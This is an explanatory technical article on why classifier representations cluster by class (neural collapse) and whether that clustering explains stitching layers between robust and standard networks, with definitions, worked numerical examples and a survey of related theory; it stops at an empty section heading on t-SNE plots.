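# Why neural network representations cluster by class, and whether clustering explains layer transfer between networks

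## What do class clustering and interchangeable layers mean?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, truck or frog. Its layers run in series, and each turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. In the later layers of a trained classifier, the numbers for pictures of the same class end up close together, however different the pictures look. Researchers call this class clustering.

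Clustering entered the study of network similarity through research on robust networks, which are trained to keep their answer when an attacker slightly alters a picture. Standard networks are trained only on ordinary pictures. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) found that the last layers of a standard network can replace those of a robust one once a simple linear map joins the two parts, and they proposed clustering as a possible reason. The finding is puzzling because the two kinds of network are usually thought to compute differently. The paper gives three reasons for that view: one can reconstruct the input picture from a robust network's internal numbers but not from a standard network's, robust networks seem to rely on a different set of image features, and they cluster their representations differently. Judging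 whether clustering explains the finding requires exact definitions, because "similar" and "transfer" each have several meanings in this literature.

### Representations and clusters

A network with m layers is a chain of functions, $f = f_m \circ \dots \circ f_1$. Here $f_{\le i}$ denotes the first i layers and $f_{>i}$ denotes the rest. The representation of an input x at layer i is the vector $f_{\le i}(x)$, which holds one activation per neuron in that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks these vectors for a set of inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron.

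The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. It multiplies its input vector by a matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and outputs the class scores. The layer before it is called the penultimate layer. Since only a linear step remains, flat boundaries must already be able to separate the classes in the penultimate representation.

Clustering asks for more than that. It compares the spread within each class with the distance between classes, and Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, put the comparison into one number for a pair of classes A and B:

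$$V(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}{2\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the mean representation of class A, and Var(A) is the average squared distance of the class's representations from that mean. A small V means tight, well-separated classes. With more than two classes, V is averaged over all pairs of classes.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that every representation is a point in the plane. Class A has four examples, at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Its mean is (0, 0) and its variance is 1. Class B has the same cross shape around (10, 0). The squared distance between the means is 100, so V = 2/200 = 0.01. If class B is centred at (2, 0) instead, V rises to 2/8 = 0.25. One example from each class then lies at (1, 0), so no classifier that uses only this layer's output can label both correctly.

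Multiplying every coordinate by ten leaves V unchanged, but stretching a single axis changes it. Suppose we move class B back to (10, 0) and stretch only the vertical axis tenfold. The variance of each class becomes 50.5 and V rises to 0.505, which means less clustering than in the overlapping case, yet a vertical line at 5 still separates the classes perfectly. So classes can be linearly separable without being clustered in this sense, and an invertible linear map can make a representation look more or less clustered. This matters for the exchange experiments, where the map that joins the two networks is linear apart from a constant shift. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave the name neural collapse to a pattern that includes the limiting case, in which each class shrinks to its mean and V goes to zero.

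### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to an ordinary one but that the network gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of resisting such inputs as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

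The network's weights are θ, the correct label is y, and the loss L grows as the answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually limits how far each pixel value can move; Balogh and Jelasity allow at most 8/255 of the full range in their experiments on small colour images. The inner maximisation is the attack. It holds the weights fixed and searches for the change δ in S that raises the loss most, in practice by taking several small steps that increase the loss and moving the result back into S whenever it falls outside. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs the attack has just found.

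Such a network's plain accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attacker has changed each input within S. Nobody can search all of S for a large network, so any reported robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### Stitching

To test whether one network can use another's representation, researchers cut both and join the pieces. Let f be the front model and g the end model. The stitched network is

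$$F = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$$

An input runs through layers 1 to i of f, then through the stitching layer T, then through the layers of g that come after layer j. Only T is trained, and the layers from f and g stay frozen, except that in the 2023 experiments normalisation layers, which rescale activations, could still update their running means and variances. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues call the combined network a Frankenstein network and credit the technique to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi.

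Some map is necessary because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose the end model g has the well-separated layout above, with class A around (0, 0) and class B around (10, 0), and assigns an example to class B if its first coordinate is greater than 5. The front model f has learned the same layout with its two neurons swapped, so class B sits around (0, 10). If f's representation is passed to g unchanged, every example of class B has a first coordinate below 5, so the stitched network classifies everything as A and scores 50%. Adding a matrix that swaps the two coordinates raises the score to 100%.

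T has to stay simple, though, because a deep network in its place could learn the task by itself, and we would then learn nothing about f or g from its success. The common choice is an affine map, $T(a) = Ma + t$, with a matrix M and a constant vector t. Even so, Balogh and Jelasity warn that a stitched network might outperform both of its donors, in which case either T was too powerful or the donors had room for improvement. A failure can also mislead, because the fitting procedure may have missed a better T. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of a stitched network as a lower bound on what the best T could achieve.

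In the convolutional networks common for images, a representation is a grid of w × h positions, each with c numbers called channels. The stitching layer is then a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the c channels at every position and doesn't mix positions. Sharing the map keeps the number of parameters in T small. With 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, the shared map has 512 × 512 weights and 512 constants, or about 263,000 parameters, while an unrestricted affine map on all 8,192 activations would have more than 67 million. The two networks can have different numbers of channels because M doesn't have to be square. If their grids differ in size, a resizing step comes first.

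### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, set out side by side the two objectives that researchers use to choose the parameters θ of T. Task loss matching asks for correct answers at the far end of the stitched network:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; L\big(g_{>j}(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)$$

Direct matching asks for a faithful copy of the end model's own representation at the point where the halves meet:

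$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \big\lVert T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \big\rVert$$

Direct matching uses neither the labels y nor the later layers of g. It is a linear regression of one representation on the other, solved in a single step with a matrix formula (the pseudoinverse). Task loss matching needs gradient descent through the frozen layers of g. Csiszárik and colleagues also use a variant that replaces the true labels with the end model's outputs, so the stitched network learns to imitate g, including its mistakes.

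Direct matching and task loss matching can produce very different maps. In the example with the swapped neurons, direct matching recovers the swap exactly. Task loss matching could also produce the swap, but it could just as well produce the map that sends a point (u, v) to (100(v − 5), 0). That map puts class A around −500 and class B around 500 on the horizontal axis, far from anything g produces, yet g still labels every point correctly. If g's scores grow with distance from its boundary, the usual training loss is even lower for this map than for the swap. Good accuracy after task loss matching therefore shows only that g's later layers can classify f's mapped representations correctly, not that those representations resemble g's own.

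### Linear probes and CKA

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen representation. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compute class probabilities from $Ph + p$, where h is the representation at some layer, and train only the matrix P and the vector p. The probe's accuracy measures how well flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. The probe's labels can differ from those used to train the network.

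Probes and stitching look like different instruments, but at the penultimate layer they nearly coincide. Only the end model's linear classifier follows T there, so the stitched network computes

$$W(Mh + t) + b = (WM)h + (Wt + b)$$

which is just another linear classifier on the front model's representation h. If the rows of W are linearly independent, a suitable M and t can reproduce any probe whatever. Task loss matching at this point is then a linear probe under another name, and the end model contributes nothing that the fitted map could not have supplied. Further back, nonlinear layers come after T and the equivalence no longer holds.

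Centered kernel alignment (CKA) involves no classifier at all. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures for the purpose. The idea is to work out, separately in each network, how similar every pair of examples is, and then to compare the two tables of similarities. If X and Y hold the two networks' representations of the same examples, with each column shifted to have mean zero, the linear version is

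$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves the score alone, but stretching one axis does not. The layout with swapped neurons scores 1 against the original. The layout with the vertical axis stretched tenfold scores about 0.47, even though an affine stitching layer could undo the stretch completely.

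Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, provided the examples' vectors are linearly independent. Under the same conditions, direct matching in stitching can reproduce any target on the examples used for fitting, so the match can only be tested on new examples.

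### Three claims about transfer

The strongest possible claim is that two networks' layers can be exchanged without any fitting, which means T is the identity in the notation above. Csiszárik and colleagues include this case only as a baseline. We would not expect it to work because two networks can hold the same information in a different order, as in the example of the swapped neurons.

A weaker claim is that layers can be exchanged after fitting an affine map T between them. Balogh and Jelasity call the last layers of two networks interchangeable in this sense, and they offer clustering as an explanation. Layers that can be exchanged without fitting also satisfy this claim, since the identity is an affine map, but the reverse does not hold. The kind of claim is the same when the two networks are trained on different datasets, as long as the end model's layers stay frozen and only T is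 trained.

"Transfer learning" usually means reusing features for a new task. Galanti and colleagues describe the standard recipe: train a network on a large classification problem, discard its final classifier, and train a new one on the penultimate representation with the few labelled examples from the new task. This involves no end model, and it depends on the representation separating classes that the network was never trained to distinguish. A successful exchange of layers does not guarantee that it will. Suppose two networks each map every cat to one point and every dog to another. A linear fit would let them exchange their last layers without error, but no classifier trained on either representation could distinguish a terrier from a spaniel.

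## Why does training group examples by class?

Ordinary training pulls each class's representations closer together, and it keeps doing so even after the network labels every training image correctly. Separable classes are enough for correct labeling, so this tightening isn't required.

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho measured how far this goes. They trained 480 convolutional networks, counting every learning rate they tried, from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). They used seven image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), and the photograph datasets CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet. Every class had the same number of training images, and each network made 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. They focused mainly on what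 they called the terminal phase of training, which starts when the network first gets essentially every training image right. They put the start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. In the penultimate layer, the spread within classes kept shrinking relative to the distance between classes long after that point.

### The four properties of neural collapse

Let K be the number of classes and $h_{k,i}$ the penultimate representation of the i-th training example of class k. The mean of class k is $\mu_k$, the mean over all examples is $\mu_G$, and $w_k$ is the row of the last layer's matrix W that produces the score for class k. Two covariance matrices describe the spread:

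$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{k,i}\,(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{k}\,(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$$

$\Sigma_W$ records how examples scatter around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ records how the class means scatter around the overall mean. Neural collapse consists of four trends as training continues:

- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_W \to 0$, so every example moves onto its class mean.
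- NC2, simplex arrangement: the centred means $\mu_k-\mu_G$ approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(K-1)$. No set of K vectors with equal pairwise angles can be further apart. The mathematical name is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- NC3, self-duality: the rows $w_k$ become proportional to the centred class means.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score is the class whose mean lies closest to h.

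Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer either minimizes squared error or maximizes the margin between classes, given the features it receives. An explanation of collapse therefore only has to account for the tight classes (NC1) and the arrangement of their means (NC2).

To track NC1 they used the ratio

$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

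where Tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix and † marks the pseudoinverse. This ratio can behave quite differently from the quantity V. For the two cross-shaped classes centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0), both equal 0.01. Stretching the vertical axis tenfold raises V to 0.505 but leaves the NC1 ratio at 0.01, because the ratio counts spread only along directions in which the class means differ. Many later papers use the plainer ratio $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_W/\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_B$, which counts spread in every direction and goes from 0.04 to 2.02 in the same example. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, chose it because the covariance version costs too much to compute at every layer after every pass through the data. So a statement that a network "has collapsed" depends somewhat on the measure behind it.

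### Why the lowest loss has tight classes

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a drastic simplification. They ignored the images and all the earlier layers, and treated each training example's final representation as a free vector that the optimiser may place anywhere. The excuse for doing so is that large networks have enough capacity to send their training examples almost anywhere. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, worked out this unconstrained features model for a training objective close to the one in common use:

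$$\min_{W,H,b}\; \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}(W h_{k,i}+b,\,k) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

Here n is the number of examples per class, H collects all the features, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the K scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The other terms are weight decay, which penalizes squared size. In practice, weight decay applies to the weights of every layer and not to the features, but smaller weights in the earlier layers produce smaller features, so the penalty on H replaces weight decay on those layers.

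Tight classes follow from an averaging argument. Hold W and b fixed and replace every feature of class k by the class mean. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the feature, which means that its value at an average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points:

$$\mathrm{CE}(W\mu_k+b,\,k)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathrm{CE}(W h_{k,i}+b,\,k)$$

The replacement therefore cannot raise the loss, and it strictly lowers the penalty if the features in a class vary. This is because their average squared length equals $\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$ plus the variance within the class, and the replacement removes that variance. So no arrangement with any spread inside a class can be a minimum.

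To find the positions of the means, we can collect the scores $w_j^\top \mu_k$ into a K × K matrix Z. Many pairs of W and H produce the same Z. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the smallest total penalty among these pairs is proportional to the sum of Z's singular values, the factors by which Z stretches space along its principal directions. With at least K feature dimensions, the whole problem is then convex in Z. It is also symmetric, because relabelling the classes doesn't change it. Averaging any Z over every possible relabelling of the classes therefore gives a matrix that is at least as good as the original, with one value along the diagonal and one other value everywhere else.

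Adding the same constant to all K scores of an example leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged but usually increases the norm, so at the optimum each example's scores sum to zero. This leaves only the scale of Z undetermined, so Z is a multiple of $I-\frac1K \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Splitting Z into W and H with the smallest penalty makes each $w_k$ proportional to $\mu_k$ and gives the means equal lengths and pairwise cosines of $-1/(K-1)$, which is the simplex arrangement. At the optimal scale, any further increase would add more to the penalty than it removes from the loss.

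Zhu and colleagues proved that with balanced classes and at least K feature dimensions, every global minimum has this form. They also showed that with more than K dimensions, the objective has no other local minima. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the objective decreases in some direction, so gradient descent from a random start should not get stuck.

### Three classes in a plane

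With K = 3 the simplex arrangement is three vectors at 120 degrees to one another, with pairwise cosines of −1/2. Give each a length of 2 and let each classifier row equal its class mean:

$$\mu_1=(2,\,0),\quad \mu_2=(-1,\,\sqrt3),\quad \mu_3=(-1,\,-\sqrt3)$$

An example at $\mu_1$ gets a score of 4 for its own class and −2 for each of the others. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.995, for a loss of about 0.005. If half the class's examples move to (2, 1) and half to (2, −1), the class mean stays the same, but each example is closer to one of the wrong classes. This scattering is worse on both measures, raising the average loss to 0.014 and the average squared length from 4 to 5.

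Moving the means is just as costly. The table keeps every length at 2 and lets the classifier rows follow the means.

| Angles between the three means | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 120°, 120°, 120° (in a plane) | 0.005 |
| 90°, 135°, 135° (in a plane) | 0.014 |
| 90°, 90°, 90° (in three dimensions) | 0.036 |

In the lopsided arrangement, the loss falls a little for the class that has moved away from the others and rises much more for the two classes that have moved together, because the loss grows roughly exponentially as the gap between scores narrows. The three perpendicular vectors share a component that adds to their length without changing any gap between scores. Subtracting their overall mean from the features and from the classifier rows removes this component, which cuts each squared length from 4 to 8/3 and leaves three vectors at 120 degrees to each other.

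### What the model leaves out

This argument doesn't depend on the content of the images, so it would work just as well if somebody assigned the labels at random. Zhu and colleagues found that large networks trained on random labels do collapse. Tight clusters of training examples are therefore no evidence that a network has found what the members of a class have in common, since it may have memorised which images belong together.

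The model also describes only where the minimum lies, not how training reaches it. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyzed the entire training path for cross-entropy without weight decay. Scaling up a correct solution then always lowers the loss, so no finite minimum exists and only the direction of the weights can converge. They proved that this direction converges to collapse. The proof requires balanced classes, a number of classes that is a power of two, and a special starting point built from matrices of +1s and −1s. With eight or more classes, the network can initially move away from collapse by natural measures of distance, and convergence can be extremely slow.

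In practice, training seems to need weight decay to reach collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran about 3,900 training runs with two small convolutional architectures on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. Without weight decay, they did not see collapse within realistic training times. For plain gradient descent, this is because the rows $w_k$ sum to zero under collapse, but the gradient of cross-entropy never changes their sum. The sum therefore keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. In the 2025 proof, the weights eventually grow so large that the leftover sum no longer matters, but a run of 200 passes stops long before that.

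In the same experiments, networks trained with Adam often collapsed and networks trained with AdamW did not, although the two optimisers differ only in whether they apply weight decay before or after the step that rescales each gradient. Zhu and colleagues had reported collapse under three different optimisers and took it to be independent of the choice, but AdamW was not one of the three. In one comparison on FashionMNIST, AdamW still left the classes fairly tight, cutting the NC1 measure by 97% from its value at initialisation, against 99.5% for Adam. The larger gap was in NC3, which measures how poorly the class means align with the classifier rows. AdamW ended at 0.78 and Adam at 0.29.

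### Putting the earlier layers back

The most serious omission is depth. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) kept the features free but placed several nonlinear layers after them, each with its own weight penalty. Their layers have no constant term, so the counterpart of the simplex arrangement has perpendicular class means. They constructed solutions with a lower loss than this arrangement for at least three layers and ten classes, or four layers and six classes.

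Their solutions reduce the norm by using fewer dimensions. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) gives the same explanation, that the penalty summed over many layers approximates the rank of the feature matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses. For ten classes, the construction by Súkeník and colleagues fits the class means into five dimensions before the final nonlinearity, while the collapsed solution needs ten. Gradient descent also found low-rank solutions on MNIST and CIFAR10, more so with strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers. But in these solutions, all examples of a class still map to a single point. The paper proves that NC1 remains optimal in the last layer, and only the arrangement of the means changes.

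Weight decay is not the only cause. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) removes it and studies a stack of L linear layers on top of free features. Suppose the feature matrix and each weight matrix have a total squared size of 1. A matrix that treats r directions equally multiplies each of them by $1/\sqrt r$, and these factors multiply across layers, so the overall size of the scores is $r^{-L/2}$. With ten classes and L = 4, the simplex arrangement uses nine directions and yields 1/81, while an arrangement in two directions yields 1/4, about twenty times as large, with weights of the same total size. In the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement among a restricted family of tightly clustered solutions is a regular polygon with K corners on a circle. For ten classes, its neighbouring means are only 36 degrees apart, against about 96 degrees in the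 simplex, so the network becomes more confident in its answers but separates the classes less.

Real networks often end up near the simplex partly because of initialisation and partly because of architecture. Garrod and colleagues proved that random starting weights in sufficiently wide networks steer early training towards collapse, which remains a local optimum even when it isn't the global one. ResNets and transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so reduce the weight needed to pass information along. A plain layer needs weight for every direction it passes along, whereas a residual layer passes everything along even when all its weights are zero.

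Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved this for whole networks trained on actual data. A toy calculation illustrates most of the idea. Suppose a chain of L residual layers, each with a single weight x, has to multiply its input by $e^a$. Each layer multiplies by 1 + x, and setting x = a/L gives $(1+a/L)^L \approx e^a$. The total penalty on the weights is proportional to $L\,(a/L)^2 = a^2/L$, which approaches zero as L grows. In a deep enough residual network, moving the training examples to any desired positions therefore adds almost no penalty. The earlier layers can then be ignored in the objective, which reduces to the unconstrained features model with a fixed feature length instead of a penalty on length.

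The theorem covers cross-entropy and squared-error loss. It states that all global minima are approximately collapsed, and that the distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt L$. The assumptions are these:

- The classes are balanced, and no two training images are identical. For transformers, identical contexts must carry identical labels.
- The network normalises its representations between blocks.
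- Weight decay applies to the weights of every block and of the last layer.
- Each block contains one linear layer. With two linear layers per block, as in standard transformers, the result holds only if weight decay outside the last layer fades as depth grows.

The restriction on two-layer blocks matters because, under constant weight decay, networks built from them do not approach collapse on some datasets. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the minima it describes. But Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks by gradient descent on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a set of film reviews, and found that deeper networks collapsed more. The argument extends to any fixed number of layers at the end of the network, and according to *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), researchers have found a weaker collapse in intermediate layers.

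### Other losses, unequal classes and too few dimensions

The averaging argument for tight classes is much more robust than the symmetry argument for the simplex. It requires a loss that is convex in the features and some penalty on their size, but it holds for any number of examples per class and any number of dimensions. The symmetry argument requires classes of equal size and enough dimensions, and most known exceptions concern the arrangement of the class means.

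The choice of loss makes little difference. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) lists cross-entropy, squared error, focal loss and label smoothing as losses already known to have collapse as their minimum, and adds binary cross-entropy, which treats a K-way choice as K separate yes-or-no questions. In the paper's experiments, binary cross-entropy reached collapse on the training data faster than ordinary cross-entropy. With squared error and no constant term in the last layer, the optimal means are perpendicular instead of forming a simplex, but subtracting their overall mean turns them into a simplex, as the three-class example showed.

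Class imbalance matters more, because common classes contribute more terms to the loss than rare ones, so relabelling the classes changes the objective. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) recount the extreme case in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. The means of the rare classes merge and the network can no longer distinguish them, which Cong Fang and colleagues described in 2021 as minority collapse. Each rare class may then form a perfectly tight cluster, but at the same point as the other rare classes.

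A simplex of K means also needs at least K − 1 dimensions. Image classifiers usually have more than enough. Zhu and colleagues cite 512 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR10 and 2,048 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. With fewer than K − 1 dimensions, the means form what Garrod and colleagues call softmax codes, which maximize the smallest margin between classes. In two dimensions, this arrangement is again the regular polygon.

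The 2025 theorem on transformers excludes language models trained to predict the next word, because the same context can have many correct continuations. Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse in these models in general.

### Training data and test data

Everything so far concerns examples the network has trained on. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that the interesting question is about new examples, and that papers on collapse often left unclear which kind they meant. They defined two versions for test data. Under strong test collapse, every new example lands on the point for its most probable class. Under weak test collapse, it lands on one of the K points, though not necessarily the right one.

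Both definitions require collapse for a training set of any size. This makes the strong version unachievable, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify all future images perfectly. The weak version is possible in principle, but it would require the network to map a continuous range of images to just K points, which trained networks are unlikely to do.

Their measurements support this. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10 until the training loss was close to zero, and measured the plain ratio of within-class to between-class variance. On training data the ratio usually fell to nearly zero, though some VGG networks kept noticeable spread on CIFAR10 and STL10. On test data it levelled off well above the training value for every combination of network and dataset. They concluded that collapse is mainly an optimisation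 phenomenon and that its connection to generalisation is unclear.

As the number of CIFAR10 training images increased from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread fell on test data but rose on training data. The training spread probably rose because larger sets take longer to collapse and training stopped at a fixed loss. The drop in test spread is expected in any network whose test accuracy improves.

The objection holds for strict collapse, but new images can still cluster a good deal. Papyan and colleagues checked one property on test data by comparing each network's answer for an image with the class whose training mean was nearest. The share of disagreements fell towards zero as training went on. New images do not land exactly on the class means, but the network increasingly assigns them to the class with the nearest mean. An explanation of layer exchange that relies on clustering has to work with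 these looser test clusters.

It is less certain that clustering helps the network. Papyan and colleagues attributed better generalisation to collapse, because test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. The median gain was about 0.35 percentage points, and test accuracy fell for two of the three networks on ImageNet. Han and colleagues tested the connection by adding a term to the training objective that kept V high on CIFAR10, and the networks classified test images as well as they did without it. They also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks can memorise the training examples long before they answer new ones correctly. V started to fall during memorisation, while the network was still failing on new examples.

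## Where in a network do the clusters form, and what survives inside them?

In trained image classifiers, class clusters usually begin to form several layers before the penultimate layer, which is the layer neural collapse describes, and become tighter with depth. The earlier clusters matter because a stitching experiment can cut a network at any depth. If clusters formed only in the penultimate layer, they could at most explain why one network's linear classifier works on another network's features.

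### Information loss that turned out to be clustering

Researchers came across clusters in hidden layers while studying how much information those layers keep about the input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported experiments in which hidden layers seemed to discard information about the input during training. They measured this using mutual information, which is how much a layer's output reveals about the input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the mutual information could not have fallen. If a network has no randomness and its activation function always increases, as tanh does, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same output, so the output identifies the input. With the 4,096 equally likely inputs used in the 2017 experiments, the mutual information stays at ln 4096, or about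 8.3, throughout training.

The estimates fell because the neurons' outputs clustered. The 2017 method divided each neuron's range into bins and treated all outputs in a bin as equal, so the estimate dropped as outputs moved closer together and occupied fewer bins.

A single neuron can show how outputs cluster. In an example from Goldfeld and colleagues, the inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and the input 3 to the other. Training makes the neuron's output roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), with a weight w that keeps growing. At w = 3, the outputs for the first class are within 0.001 of −1, while the output for the input 3 is 0.97. The inputs −3 and 1 are 4 apart but give almost the same output because both fall where the tanh curve is nearly flat.

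Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden neuron to make mutual information meaningful. In a small tanh network, the information in the fifth layer rose for the first 28 passes through the data, while the representations spread out. Around pass 80, the representations began to cluster, mostly with others of their own class, and the information started to drop. A constraint that pushed the weight matrices towards orthonormality prevented both the clustering and the drop. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it, so this network did not need tight clusters to classify well.

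They also trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, and compared distances between validation images of the same digit with distances between images of different digits. The two sets of distances overlapped substantially in the raw pixels, and the convolutional layers barely changed this. The fully connected layers separated them after one pass through the training data.

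### How separation grows with depth

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, looked for a regular pattern across layers. At every layer l they computed $D_l$, the NC1 ratio on the training data without its factor 1/K. In trained networks they found

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

with ρ between 0 and 1, so each layer reduces the ratio by about the same percentage. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, ρ was 0.818, so D halved every three and a half layers. By that rate, the 19 layers before the classifier bring D down to about 2% of its value for raw pixels. Adding layers does not always help, though, as networks with 8 layers ended with a lower D than those with 20.

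This regularity develops during training. In an untrained network, D can increase with depth. The lower layers improve first, and the upper layers catch up before neural collapse sets in. He and Su did not find the pattern in networks without batch normalisation. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer.

In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN. They called a layer collapsed if less than about 20% of the total variance of its representations lay within classes. In networks that collapsed at the last layer, some earlier layer had also collapsed, as had every layer after it. Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily mark a sudden change, because a steady decline like the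 one He and Su describe would also fall below 20% at some layer.

From the first collapsed layer onwards, assigning each example to the nearest class mean was as accurate as running the whole network. The depth of that layer varies with the architecture and the dataset. In ten-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the last four layers were collapsed. The classes became tightly clustered in earlier layers, while the class means came closest to the simplex arrangement in the deepest ones.

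Rangamani and colleagues tested whether those last four layers had to learn anything. They set the weights of layers 7 to 10 to fixed simplex matrices, which contain nothing specific to the task, and trained only the first six layers. Accuracy did not drop, but fixing more than four layers lowered it. So most of the important learning happens before the collapsed layers. This does not show that two networks can exchange their last layers, because the first six layers here could adapt to the fixed ones during training, while the frozen layers of a front model cannot adapt.

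Other measurements show the same general trend. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers across a range of architectures and datasets, typically more in deeper layers. *Topological Neural Collapse* reports the same for fully connected networks with six hidden layers, averaged over ten runs per dataset. Once training had begun, the NC1 measure fell with depth, and it kept falling at every layer as training continued. In the last hidden layer, it fell from 1.25 at initialisation to 0.004 on MNIST, and from 48 to 0.0013 on CIFAR100.

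### Linear separability comes before nearest class means

A linear probe can separate the classes at a layer where choosing the nearest class mean still often gives the wrong class. Suppose class A has examples at (−4, −4) and (4, 4), and class B has the same two points shifted right by 2, at (−2, −4) and (6, 4). The class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0). Choosing the nearer mean puts the boundary where the first coordinate is 1, which misclassifies one example of each class. But the first coordinate minus the second is 0 for both examples of A and 2 for both examples of B, so a linear probe can classify all four correctly.

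An invertible linear map can turn this layout into a clustered one. Replacing the first coordinate with the difference between the coordinates raises nearest-mean accuracy from 50% to 100% and lowers D from 16 to 0. He and Su attribute the decline of D across layers to the nonlinear steps because, they argue, linear maps leave D roughly unchanged. Linear maps may do so in the networks they measured, but not in general. A stitching layer can therefore do some of the clustering if the front model has already made the classes linearly separable.

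### Why t-SNE plots are weak evidence

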